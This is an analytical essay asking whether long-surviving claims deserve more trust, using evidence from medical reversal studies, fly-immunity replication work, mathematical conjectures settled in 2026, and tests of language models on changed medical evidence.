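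Laboratory work falls in between. When researchers build on a false finding, their experiments will often fail, which is one way conflicts between facts come to light. But a student whose experiment fails may blame her own technique and tell only her supervisor, so the people who rely on the finding don't hear about the test.

Even where the reply succeeds, the support comes from a belief's use, not its age. An AI should therefore ask how many people have relied on a claim, what would have happened to them if it were wrong, and whether anyone else would have heard about it. A figure that thousands of engineers relied on last year has been tested more than a remedy that sat in an unread manuscript for five centuries.

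## How often established findings in medicine and biology fail when tested

Researchers in medicine and biology have rechecked old claims and counted how many held up, so the arguments about age can be compared with evidence. If lasting is itself a good sign, older claims should fail less often when somebody finally tests them. If only tests count, age should make no difference to the reliability of claims with the same test record. A study that could settle this would have to record both how old each claim was and which tests it had already passed, and hardly any studies do.

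### How long conclusions about liver disease lasted

One of the longest records comes from liver medicine. For *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010), Poynard, Thabut and colleagues took the conclusion that best summed up each of 474 articles on hepatitis and cirrhosis published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists judged each conclusion true, obsolete or false without seeing its date, journal or authors, and three votes decided the verdict. The panel first voted in 2000 and revised its verdicts in 2009, when it counted 284 conclusions (60%) as still true, 90 (19%) as obsolete and 100 (21%) as false.

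A conclusion from 1950 has had far more time to fail than one from 1995, so we can learn little from these percentages about how failure depends on age. To measure this, Poynard and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to measure how long patients live. At each age, they took only the conclusions that had lasted that long and calculated what share of them failed next. They estimated that 85% of the conclusions survived for 20 years and 52% for 40 years, with a half-life of 45 years.

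On these figures, a 20-year-old conclusion was less likely to survive the next 20 years than a new one. About 85% of new conclusions survived 20 years, but only about 61% of those survived another 20 (52 ÷ 85). The hazard rate averaged about 0.8% a year in the first 20 years and about 2.5% a year in the next 20. With a constant hazard rate, 72% would have survived to 40 years (0.85 × 0.85) rather than 52%, and with a Lindy effect, even more would have.

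I would not lean on that result, though.

The study's weak point is its dates of failure. In the first version, from 2002, a conclusion that had failed long ago could count as surviving until the study ended. Critics objected, so for the 2010 version the researchers estimated the year each of the 190 failed conclusions became obsolete or false. An estimate ten years too late can move a failure from a conclusion's first twenty years into the next twenty.

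The panel followed the conclusions over time only from 2000 to 2009. In that period it demoted three of the 285 conclusions it had called true in 2000, or about 0.1% a year. A half-life of 45 years implies a rate of about 1.5% a year, or about 37 demotions. The specialists may have been slow to overturn their own earlier verdicts. Or the conclusions that had lasted until 2000 may have been the ones more likely to last, as we would expect under a Lindy effect.

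Age is also hard to separate from date in this study. Only conclusions published by 1969 could have reached the age of 40 by 2009, so the later part of the curve describes the medicine of the 1940s to the 1960s. Of the 110 articles from 1945 to 1964, 6 scored high for their methods, compared with 106 of the 244 from 1980 to 1999. But the method score did not predict which conclusions survived, so this difference does not seem to explain the steeper losses after 20 years. A discovery can also cast doubt on claims of every age at once. When researchers identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, doctors had to rethink their beliefs about unexplained hepatitis, whether those dated from 1955 or 1985.

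The figures for 50-year survival are inconsistent. When Poynard and colleagues split the articles by whether the first author had an above-average citation record, about half of the conclusions in each group survived for 50 years. When they separated the 33 articles by the most cited authors from the other 441, only 35% of the conclusions in the larger group survived that long.

Nearly half of the failed conclusions were obsolete rather than false. A conclusion that one drug works better than another becomes obsolete when a third drug replaces both, but it can still be true. The "half-life of truth" therefore partly measures how long conclusions stay useful.

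Whether a conclusion was positive or negative made more difference to its survival than who wrote it or how well they had designed the study. After 50 years, 72% of the negative conclusions (for example, that a treatment made no difference) still stood, compared with 40% of the positive ones. Poynard and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that most published findings are false, so a report of no effect is usually right. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two kinds of claim start with different odds. If one candidate treatment in five works, the claim that a treatment works starts at odds of 1 to 4, and the claim that it doesn't starts at 4 to 1.

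Part of the gap must come from obsolescence, however. The panel called 25% of the positive conclusions obsolete but only 2% of the negative ones. The paper takes these figures to show that obsolescence doesn't explain the difference, but they suggest the opposite, because a treatment that works can still become obsolete when a better treatment replaces it.

### Two half-lives for surgery

Estimates of how long surgical findings stay true vary widely. In 1997 John Hall and Cameron Platell reviewed abstracts from a surgical journal and estimated that surgical statements become false at a rate of 0.75% a year, with a half-life of 45 years, according to The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*. James, Smith and colleagues (2021) estimated a half-life of 200 years in *Half-life of surgical truth in general surgery*. They asked 15 senior surgeons which of 293 conclusions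 from the *British Journal of Surgery*, starting with its first issues in 1913, were true.

Only 137 of the 293 conclusions (46.8%) were accepted by a majority of the surgeons, a smaller share than in the liver study despite the longer half-life. The 200-year half-life comes from a straight line that falls by 0.25 percentage points a year, or 50 points in 200 years. If the line averages about 50% over a century of articles, it runs from about 62% for the newest to 37% for the oldest. The surgeons therefore doubted more than a third of the newest conclusions, and their doubts grew only slowly with a conclusion's age.

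In this archive, older conclusions were more likely to be wrong. This doesn't refute the Lindy argument, which is about claims that people still accept, because the archive includes conclusions that surgeons abandoned generations ago. But it matters for a language model, whose training text may include an article from 1913 even if nobody has believed it since 1930. The age of a document therefore doesn't show how long people went on accepting its claim.

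### Medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. For example, patients were wearing compression stockings as early as the 1930s, and national guidelines later recommended them after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. A trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, published in 2009, found clots in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who avoided them. The stockings also increased adverse events, which occurred in 5% of patients who wore them and 1% of those who didn't.

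Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) list this trial in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, 1,373 of new practices and 1,644 of established ones. In 415 of the 1,644, the established practice did no better than the alternative. The team removed 19 of these because systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, had contradicted them. That left 396 reversals, or 24% of the trials of established practices. The paper's headline figure is 13%, but that is a share of all 3,017 trials, including those of new practices, which could not have produced a reversal.

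Other counts differ widely. *A decade of reversal* (2013), by the oncologist Vinay Prasad and colleagues, covered ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Evidence Reversal* (2017), by Qureshi, covered 17 years of the same journal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (2021), by Haslam, Gill and colleagues, covered three cancer journals.

| Study | Where the trials appeared | Trials of established practices | Share that were reversals |
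|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 40% |
| Qureshi | The same journal, 2000–2016 | 611 | 54% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 13% |

Some of the spread probably comes from how each team handled unclear results. Prasad's team counted 146 reversals and 138 reaffirmations, in which the established practice beat a lesser one. The other 79 trials were inconclusive. Without them, 51% were reversals, close to Qureshi's figure.

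A trial can fail to show a benefit even when there is one. The list by Herrera-Perez and colleagues includes a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. Chance could explain that difference, but the interval also includes a substantial benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals on the list and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no systematic review. If only the confirmed reversals count, the share of reversals falls from 24% to 13%.

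A reversal also doesn't always mean that the practice never worked. Ruchon, Grad and colleagues describe one example, aspirin, in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*. For decades, doctors recommended it to people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. As smoking declined and the general risk of heart disease fell, there was less for aspirin to prevent, but it still caused bleeding in the stomach and gut. As with beta-blockers, the old claim may have been right about the patients of its time.

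### Which practices get a trial

None of these percentages measures the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers run trials where they have doubts. Nobody randomly withholds insulin from people with type 1 diabetes, for example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless, and researchers test the 100 practices they doubt most. If 40 of those are useless, the trials will reverse 40% of the practices they test, although only 10% of all the practices are useless. Leading journals may also prefer to publish trials that overturn an established practice.

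*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that guidelines on digestive diseases seldom reverse a recommendation, and points out that the 40% figure comes only from trials that rigorously tested standard care. But rare reversals are not very reassuring, because most of these recommendations rest on weak evidence, such as expert opinion, and strong trials may seldom test them. The specialist societies that write guidelines can also be slow to accept evidence against their own practices. A recommendation could therefore last for decades without being tested in a good trial.

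Claims that have passed a good test seem to do better. Ruchon and colleagues followed up 408 trials that had been summarized for family doctors between 2002 and 2005. Editors had selected the trials for sound methods and for outcomes that matter to patients. By 2019, later evidence had reversed 35 of them, or 9%. In 18 cases a treatment that had looked better turned out not to be, and in the other 17 a treatment that had looked no better turned out to work. For example, a 2003 trial with 184 children found that a steroid made no important difference to how soon a sore throat stopped hurting, but a 2009 review of eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours earlier.

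The 9% and 40% figures are not fully comparable, because Prasad's team counted only practices that somebody had gone back to test, while Ruchon and colleagues counted every trial in their sample. Ruchon and colleagues did not separate the findings that later research had confirmed from those that nobody had revisited, so some findings may appear stable only because nobody has retested them. The comparison still makes sense if it matters how a practice became established. According to Ruchon and colleagues, the practices Prasad's team counted had entered medicine without good evidence, so they had been used for years without being properly tested.

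### The missing ages

To tell whether a practice's age predicts the result of its trial, we need to know how long doctors had already used both the practices that failed and those that passed. Haslam and colleagues recorded this only for the failures. The 64 cancer practices they counted as reversals had been in use for a median of at least 9 years, with a range from 1 to 50. They describe theirs as the first reversal study to look at how long practices were used before being reversed.

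About half of the reversed practices were more than nine years old, but we can't tell whether age is a good or bad sign without knowing the ages of the successful practices. If half of those were also more than nine years old, the likelihood ratio for being that old would be 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and age would tell us nothing. If 75% were, the ratio would be 1.5, and age would count in a practice's favour. If only 25% were, the ratio would be 0.5, and age would count against it. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

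The list of 396 reversals includes both old and new practices. Doctors had used hormone treatment after the menopause since the 1940s. They had used one kind of heart catheter since the 1970s, and a 2005 trial found it unhelpful in heart failure. An automatic chest-compression machine for cardiac arrest went on sale in the United States after 2002 and failed a trial in 2006.

Dating a practice is also difficult. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they found proof of its use outside trials. They warn that the internet sometimes made newer practices easier to document, while older ones sometimes had more historical commentary. A practice's age may therefore have affected whether it was counted.

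### Five decades of claims about fly immunity

One data set in biology records both the date of each claim and what later research found about it. In the ReproSci project, the immunologist Bruno Lemaitre and his colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, examined 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011 on how fruit flies fight infection. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* analyses the 1,006 major claims in those papers. For each claim, the team searched later papers for evidence that confirmed or contradicted it. They did not require an exact repeat of the original experiment, because they wanted to know whether the claim held up when others tested it differently.

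Initially, 285 of the claims were unchallenged, meaning no later study had tried to confirm or refute them. The team and several other laboratories tested 45 of these, and 38 failed. After those experiments, 61% of all the claims were verified, 7% were contradicted, 24% were still unchallenged, and the rest were partly verified or mixed. Published studies alone had shown only 31 claims to be false, so the 45 tests more than doubled the number of known failures.

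One finding that failed came from a 2005 paper, which reported that a gene called *wntD* restrains part of the fly's immune response. Flies without a working copy of the gene had reacted too strongly to one kind of bacteria and were more likely to die from another. The ReproSci team tested flies with a different mutation in the same gene and found neither effect. They suspect that the original mutant flies also differed from normal ones in other genes.

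The team chose 31 of the 45 claims because they looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. It chose the other 14 because they were easy to test, and 7 of those failed. Because most of the claims were picked for looking suspicious, the overall failure rate of 84% (38 of 45) does not mean that 84% of untested claims are false. The 14 easy-to-test claims are a better guide to untested claims in general, but the sample is so small that the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

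The suspicious claims were often suspicious because researchers had told one another that they could not reproduce the results, but had not published their failures. Most of these claims (26 of the 31) had appeared in prominent journals, where other laboratories would have noticed them. So some of the claims had in effect already failed tests, but anyone who relied on published papers, as a language model mostly does, would not have known about the failures.

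Lemaitre's team estimated how many claims in the whole field would fail if somebody tested them all. They counted untested claims as false if they conflicted with current knowledge and true if they fitted it, and they counted half of the unclear ones as false. This gives an estimate of about 14%, while EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases* puts the figure between 15% and 18%. Untested claims are common in medicine too. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis looked at clinical studies cited more than 1,000 times. Later research had found similar results for 44% and contradicted 16%, but nobody had repeated 24%.

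### Did the older fly claims do better?

Research had contradicted none of the claims in papers up to about 1991, but there were only 29 of those papers. It had contradicted 4.6% of claims from 1992 to 1996, 7.7% from 1997 to 2001, 8.3% from 2002 to 2006 and 6.1% from 2007 to 2011. These figures seem to favour the older claims, especially as research had had longer to contradict them.

The differences between periods were small enough to be due to chance. In a statistical model that also accounted for the journal, the university and the authors, the year of publication made almost no difference. The project's explanations for the trend don't depend on age either. The first researchers in a field may find the largest and most obvious effects and leave subtler ones for later researchers. As fly immunity became fashionable, the field also attracted laboratories with less experience in it. Among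 laboratories that started after 1995, 8.1% of claims failed, compared with 2.6% among older ones. If either explanation is right, a reader who knew the size of an effect or the experience of the laboratory would learn little more from the date.

The paper's reviewers, whose reports *eLife* published alongside it, objected to the model because it groups claims that nobody tested with claims that others verified. Work from less prestigious journals and universities attracts fewer follow-up studies, so its errors are more likely to go unnoticed, and the model counts them as successes. The same could happen to claims from any period that later researchers neglected.

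One reviewer described the project as closer to an expert assessment of the literature than to a set of independent replications. Two people made most of the judgments, and Lemaitre co-wrote 44 of the 400 papers. But the team posted every verdict on a public website and invited researchers in the field to object. By the time it replied to the reviewers, it had changed the status of only three claims in response to objections.

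### Refuted claims that people keep citing

Lemaitre told EPFL that findings nobody can replicate are usually forgotten within 10 to 15 years, and that this is the most effective way science corrects them. This was his impression, not a measurement. If he is right, a claim that researchers still rely on after 20 years deserves more trust than an equally old published claim that they don't rely on.

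Studies of citations suggest that scientists can be slow to abandon a finding after it has been contradicted. In 1993, two large observational studies reported less heart disease among people who took vitamin E. Randomised trials later found no such benefit. In 2007, Athina Tatsioni and colleagues reported that half of the 2005 articles citing the 1993 studies still viewed the vitamin favourably.

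Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that papers that had failed in large replication projects were cited more often than papers that had passed. Only 12% of the citations made after a failure mentioned it. The papers they studied came from psychology, economics and general science journals, so the exact figure may not apply to medicine. But the study shows how a language model could learn a refuted claim from recent text. If most new papers cite the claim without mentioning the failure, it will look well supported and up to date.

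### Claims of similar age with different test records

The fly project comes closest to separating age from testing, because every claim in it was well over a decade old when the team finished. Before the new experiments, other studies had followed up 721 of the 1,006 claims and verified 603 (84%). Of the 14 claims without follow-up that the team chose to test for convenience, 50% held up. Since both groups were old, age alone can't explain the difference.

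One reviewer suggested that the 84% may be too high, because researchers tend to find what they expect and journals prefer results that confirm earlier work. If laboratories published every confirmation but only one failure in five, the 31 published failures would represent 155 actual failures, and the share of verified claims would fall to 71%. That is still above 50%, but within the range of uncertainty for the 14 convenient claims. The comparison therefore supports the view that testing matters more than how long a claim has survived, but it is far from proof.

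ReproSci also can't show that a claim's age is irrelevant to its reliability. Finding out would take random samples of unchallenged claims from, say, 1980, 1995 and 2010, all tested the same way. If the oldest claims held up best, their age would be evidence of unrecorded tests. ReproSci has only 14 claims that weren't chosen because someone doubted them, which is far too few for this comparison. In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, nearly half of the claims from leading journals failed, but its papers span only three years, so it can't settle the question either.

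In medicine and biology, nobody has measured how much a claim's age adds to its credibility once its tests are known. The survival formula also requires separate rates for how often true and false claims are dropped, and none of these studies provides them. Until somebody measures these, an AI has little reason to give a claim extra credit for age in these fields. It should trust a fly-immunity claim from 2008 that two independent laboratories confirmed more than one from 1998 that nobody followed up.

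## How long-standing mathematical beliefs fared when they were settled

Poynard's team needed a panel of specialists to vote on which old conclusions about liver disease were true. Mathematics allows a cleaner test of whether beliefs that survive longer are more likely to be true, because a proof or disproof settles a question for good. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, calls mathematics the only discipline where people can pose a problem and solve it unambiguously a century later. Mathematical facts also don't change with the patients or the decade, so a theorem can't go out of date as the beta-blocker claim did.

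### Old proofs that computers have checked

Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. In 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs of two theorems that mathematicians had accepted for decades.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Fermat stated it in 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof, which its Claude model had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to produce such a proof, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since experts were already sure of the theorem. They had good reason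 to be sure, because a colleague refereeing the proof Wiles first announced in 1993 found a serious gap within months, and Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair it.

The other was the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Scientific American, the proof takes up to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Hardly anyone could check all of that, and *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, uses its history to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but one large part was unfinished. Many mathematicians relied on the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished that part in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

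In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but confirmed the theorem.

Some accepted proofs have turned out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake, though the theorem is true. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem that is false. Carlos Simpson published a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky did not accept that his proof was wrong until 2013. Few people had a reason to check that theorem closely, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification are among the most closely studied results in mathematics.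 We can therefore infer little about ordinary published theorems from the success of those two. Someone would have to formalise a random sample of ordinary theorems to estimate how many are wrong.

### Beliefs without proofs

A conjecture is a statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. AI systems settled several famous conjectures in late 2026. The table also includes two hypotheses that computer scientists used as working assumptions and a widely held guess about matrix multiplication.

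| Belief | Stated | What experts expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis: all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, have real part 1/2 | 1859 | True, with some doubters | Proved, November 2026 |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture: any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly | Possible counterexamples known since the 1970s | False | Disproved, December 2026 |
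| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture: a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron | Weaker form of a 1957 conjecture | No settled view | Disproved, November 2026 |
| 3SUM hypothesis: finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps | 1995 | True | Refuted, October 2026 |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis: finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | By 2010 | True | Refuted, October 2026 |
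| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n² steps | Open since 1969 | True, according to many | False: about n^(9/4) steps, November 2026 |

The Riemann hypothesis is the oldest of these beliefs, and it is still unsettled. Mathematicians have computed more than 12 trillion zeros, all of which lie where Riemann expected. Ivić (2003), in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, saw "serious grounds for doubting its truth". *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) answered such arguments.

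Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. This was a severe test, since a faulty proof would almost certainly have failed at least one of these checks. Passing them gave better grounds for believing the hypothesis than had accumulated in the 167 years since Riemann proposed it.

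Mathematicians don't always believe a conjecture is true. Nakamura (2022) reports in *Trace Embeddings from Zero Surgery Homeomorphisms* that the historical consensus among experts was that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was false. Many other four-dimensional spaces have "exotic" versions, which match them continuously but not smoothly, so experts expected the sphere to have one too. An AI that treated decades without a counterexample as a sign of truth would have moved away from the experts' view.

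For most of that time, searching for a counterexample hardly tested the conjecture. To tell two smooth spaces apart, mathematicians compute an invariant, a quantity that must be equal if the spaces match, but the invariants they had were typically zero for every candidate sphere, exotic or not. Jacob Rasmussen's new invariant offered a way to tell them apart. In *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture*, Freedman, Gompf and colleagues (2009) used it in two computationally intensive tests, and both gave zero. Six days after they posted the paper, Selman Akbulut proved that every candidate in the family they planned to study was an ordinary sphere. Later, Ciprian Manolescu and Lisa Piccirillo found five knots, any one of which would have disproved the conjecture if it had a property called sliceness. Nakamura showed that none of them had it.

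OpenAI published the disproof in six papers dated 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof shows that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many. A second argument in the papers uses a method that Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) points out that this argument has no Lean proof yet.

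In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that in a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions, a path of at most n − d edges joins any two corners. The conjecture stood for 53 years, until Francisco Santos found a counterexample with 86 faces in 43 dimensions. Researchers could still hope that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed power of n, a weaker claim known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation. An OpenAI system disproved it, and Lean checked the proof.

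### An old assumption with a short refutation

The failure of the 3SUM hypothesis is the most difficult case for anyone who trusts beliefs that have survived for a long time, because its survival seemed to be good evidence for it. A faster algorithm would have refuted it, and many people looked for one. Computer scientists had also shown that a faster algorithm for any of dozens of other problems would give a faster one for 3SUM, so people working on those problems were testing the hypothesis too.

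*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reported faster algorithms that an Anthropic model had found. The exponents fell only slightly, from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths, but the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses ruled out any such reduction. Both algorithms rely on the same new subroutine, so the two refutations are closer to a single surprise than to two independent ones.

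*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subroutine came from modifying techniques published in 1981 and 1982. It also presents a different method for 3SUM on whole numbers that needs only simple subtraction tricks and takes about five pages to explain. The hypothesis had therefore lasted three decades even though a short refutation was possible all along.

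Researchers who know the same methods tend to miss the same things. If a fast algorithm exists and each of 100 researchers has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.6% when they search independently, but can be as high as 95% when they all try the same ideas.

Many researchers believed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, and they should have become slightly less confident as the years passed. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that the exponent is below 3, and later work lowered the upper bound to about 2.37. Better algorithms could have confirmed the belief, but refuting it required a proof that no algorithm could do better than some exponent above 2, and researchers had very few tools for that. The belief was therefore in little danger of refutation, while each decade in which nobody reached 2 was mild evidence against it. The result described in Andreas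 Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) would refute the belief if it holds.

### Conjectures survive proof as well as disproof

A medical claim that people have accepted for fifty years has at least gone unrefuted for that long. A conjecture that has been open for fifty years has also gone unrefuted, but nobody has proved it either, which counts against it. How much weight each fact deserves depends on whether a refutation or a proof would have been easier to find.

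Suppose mathematicians prove true conjectures of some kind at a rate p per year and disprove false ones at a rate d. By the same reasoning as for the survival of claims in general, t years of remaining open multiply the odds that a conjecture is true by

e^((d − p)t)

If a conjecture starts with a 50% probability of being true and stays open for fifty years, that probability rises to 73% when d is 3% and p is 1%. It falls to 27% when the two rates are swapped. When the rates are equal, it stays at 50% however long the conjecture remains open.

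A statement about whole numbers can be hard to disprove even though a computer can check millions of cases. The Mertens conjecture is an example. It concerns a total calculated from the whole numbers from 1 to n, leaving out any that can be divided by a square larger than 1. Each remaining number adds 1 to the total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. For n = 10 the total is −1. The conjecture says that for every n above 1, the total stays between −√n and √n.

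In 1885, Thomas Stieltjes believed he had proved a result even stronger than the Riemann hypothesis, and he proposed the bound now called the Mertens conjecture in a letter. Franz Mertens published it in 1897 after checking every n up to 10,000. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Their proof shows that the bound must eventually fail but doesn't identify where, and later searches up to 10^16 found no violation. Those searches were almost worthless as evidence, because the conjecture would have passed them whether it was true or false. Theory was a better guide, because Albert Ingham had shown in 1942 that the conjecture would require some very unlikely relations among the zeros of the zeta function, which led many experts to doubt it before it was disproved.

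The 12 trillion zeros may have been similarly misleading evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. Trefethen, writing three months before the proof, said that they did not make it 99.9999999999% proved. He also estimated that if a later zero had been out of place, the effect on the number of primes would have been too small for today's computers to detect. Using the hypothesis to count primes would therefore not have exposed it as false. Trefethen speculates that problems may stay open for a century because they have few measurable consequences, which leaves mathematicians with little to work from. If he is right, a conjecture's long survival mostly shows that it is hard to prove or disprove.

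### What the counts can tell

The conjectures in the table are famous cases, not a representative sample. AI companies choose which problems to attack and which successes to announce. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, complains that these announcements don't disclose all the problems the systems attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate. False beliefs may also be over-represented among the early results if AI systems find counterexamples and algorithms more easily than general proofs. Adamczewski mentions two more conjectures that were disproved earlier in 2026, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, both of which dated from before 1950.

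Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, made a more systematic count using 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which had been settled by January 2012. The data fitted a constant chance of about 1% a year that an open conjecture would be settled, which implies an average wait of 100 years and no Lindy effect. But other patterns fitted about as well, and the list probably omits many conjectures that mathematicians settled quickly. Hisano and Sornette also counted proofs and disproofs together, so their figures can't show whether older conjectures are more often true.

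Hisano and Sornette's forecast for the P versus NP problem shows how easy it is to misuse a hazard rate. The problem, which dates from about 1971, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They gave a 41% chance that someone would solve it by 2024. That is the chance that a conjecture with a 1% annual hazard rate is solved within 53 years of being stated. But the problem was still open in 2012, so the forecast should have counted only the next 12 years, which gives a chance of about 11% at the same rate. The problem was still open in 2026.

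A constant rate also doesn't account for a sudden change in methods. Quanta Magazine reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The Riemann hypothesis and the smooth Poincaré conjecture were settled within the next three months. Conjectures of every age became easier to settle at about the same time.

Adamczewski's own study gave AI models 492 little-known conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and asked them to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The best model in the full test settled 147 of them, at an average cost of about $10 each. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, so their survival was only weak evidence that they were true. For example, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2015 that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as a certain sum of two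 counts of primes. But 51,156 can too, and the model's disproof cost $41.

The study lists the year and outcome of the conjectures that cost most to settle. Of 23 near the top of the list, 7 date from before 2020, and the models proved 3 of those and disproved 4. They proved 13 of the 16 newer ones. Much of this difference comes from Peter Bala, who made 11 of the newer conjectures and was right about 10. Without his, the models proved 3 of the 5 newer ones. The numbers are tiny, but in this group a conjecture's author seems to be a better guide to its truth than its age.

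## Whether language models already favour older claims

Language models could favour older claims even though nobody instructs them to. They recall frequently repeated claims best, and older claims have had more time to be repeated in the training text.

Suppose doctors accept one answer to a medical question from 1990 to 2015 and then switch to another, and 100 web pages a year repeat whichever answer is current. Text collected in 2023 then contains 2,500 pages with the old answer and 800 with the new one, even though no new page has repeated the old answer since 2015. The new answer will not catch up until 2040.

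This assumes that people write the same amount every year. If the number of new pages doubles every five years, the new answer catches up with the old one in about 2020 and is twice as common in 2023. Copying therefore favours an old claim for a while after a field drops it. How long depends on how much new text people write, and the advantage lasts longer if they keep repeating the claim after it has been refuted, as they did with vitamin E.

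Real training text seems to skew towards years before its cutoff. The main training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, runs to 2023, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text mentions 2008 more often than any other year. The years mentioned are only a rough guide to when people wrote the text, since a page from 2020 can mention 2008.

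### Medical questions whose answers changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested models on questions made from the abstracts of reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence and often updates its reviews. The full set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions based on abstracts from 2000 to early 2024. The answer to each question is that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not sufficient to decide. A smaller set, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 cases in which a later review of the same question reached a different verdict. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may, though the benefit may be small.

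Eight models answered the questions from stored knowledge alone. The table shows how well their answers to the 512 changed questions matched the old and the new verdicts. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to the three kinds of answer.

| Model | Score against old verdicts | Score against new verdicts | Answers that gave the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
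| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

These figures are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. Six models matched the old verdicts slightly better, while Llama and OLMo matched the new ones better. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33 against either set. The models' answers to these questions seem to reflect little knowledge of either verdict.

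A model's general caution also affects the result. Of the old verdicts, 46% were "not enough information", compared with 31% of the new ones. A model that always gave that answer would therefore give the outdated verdict 46% of the time, and one that always answered "supported" would give it 30% of the time, even though neither had memorised anything.

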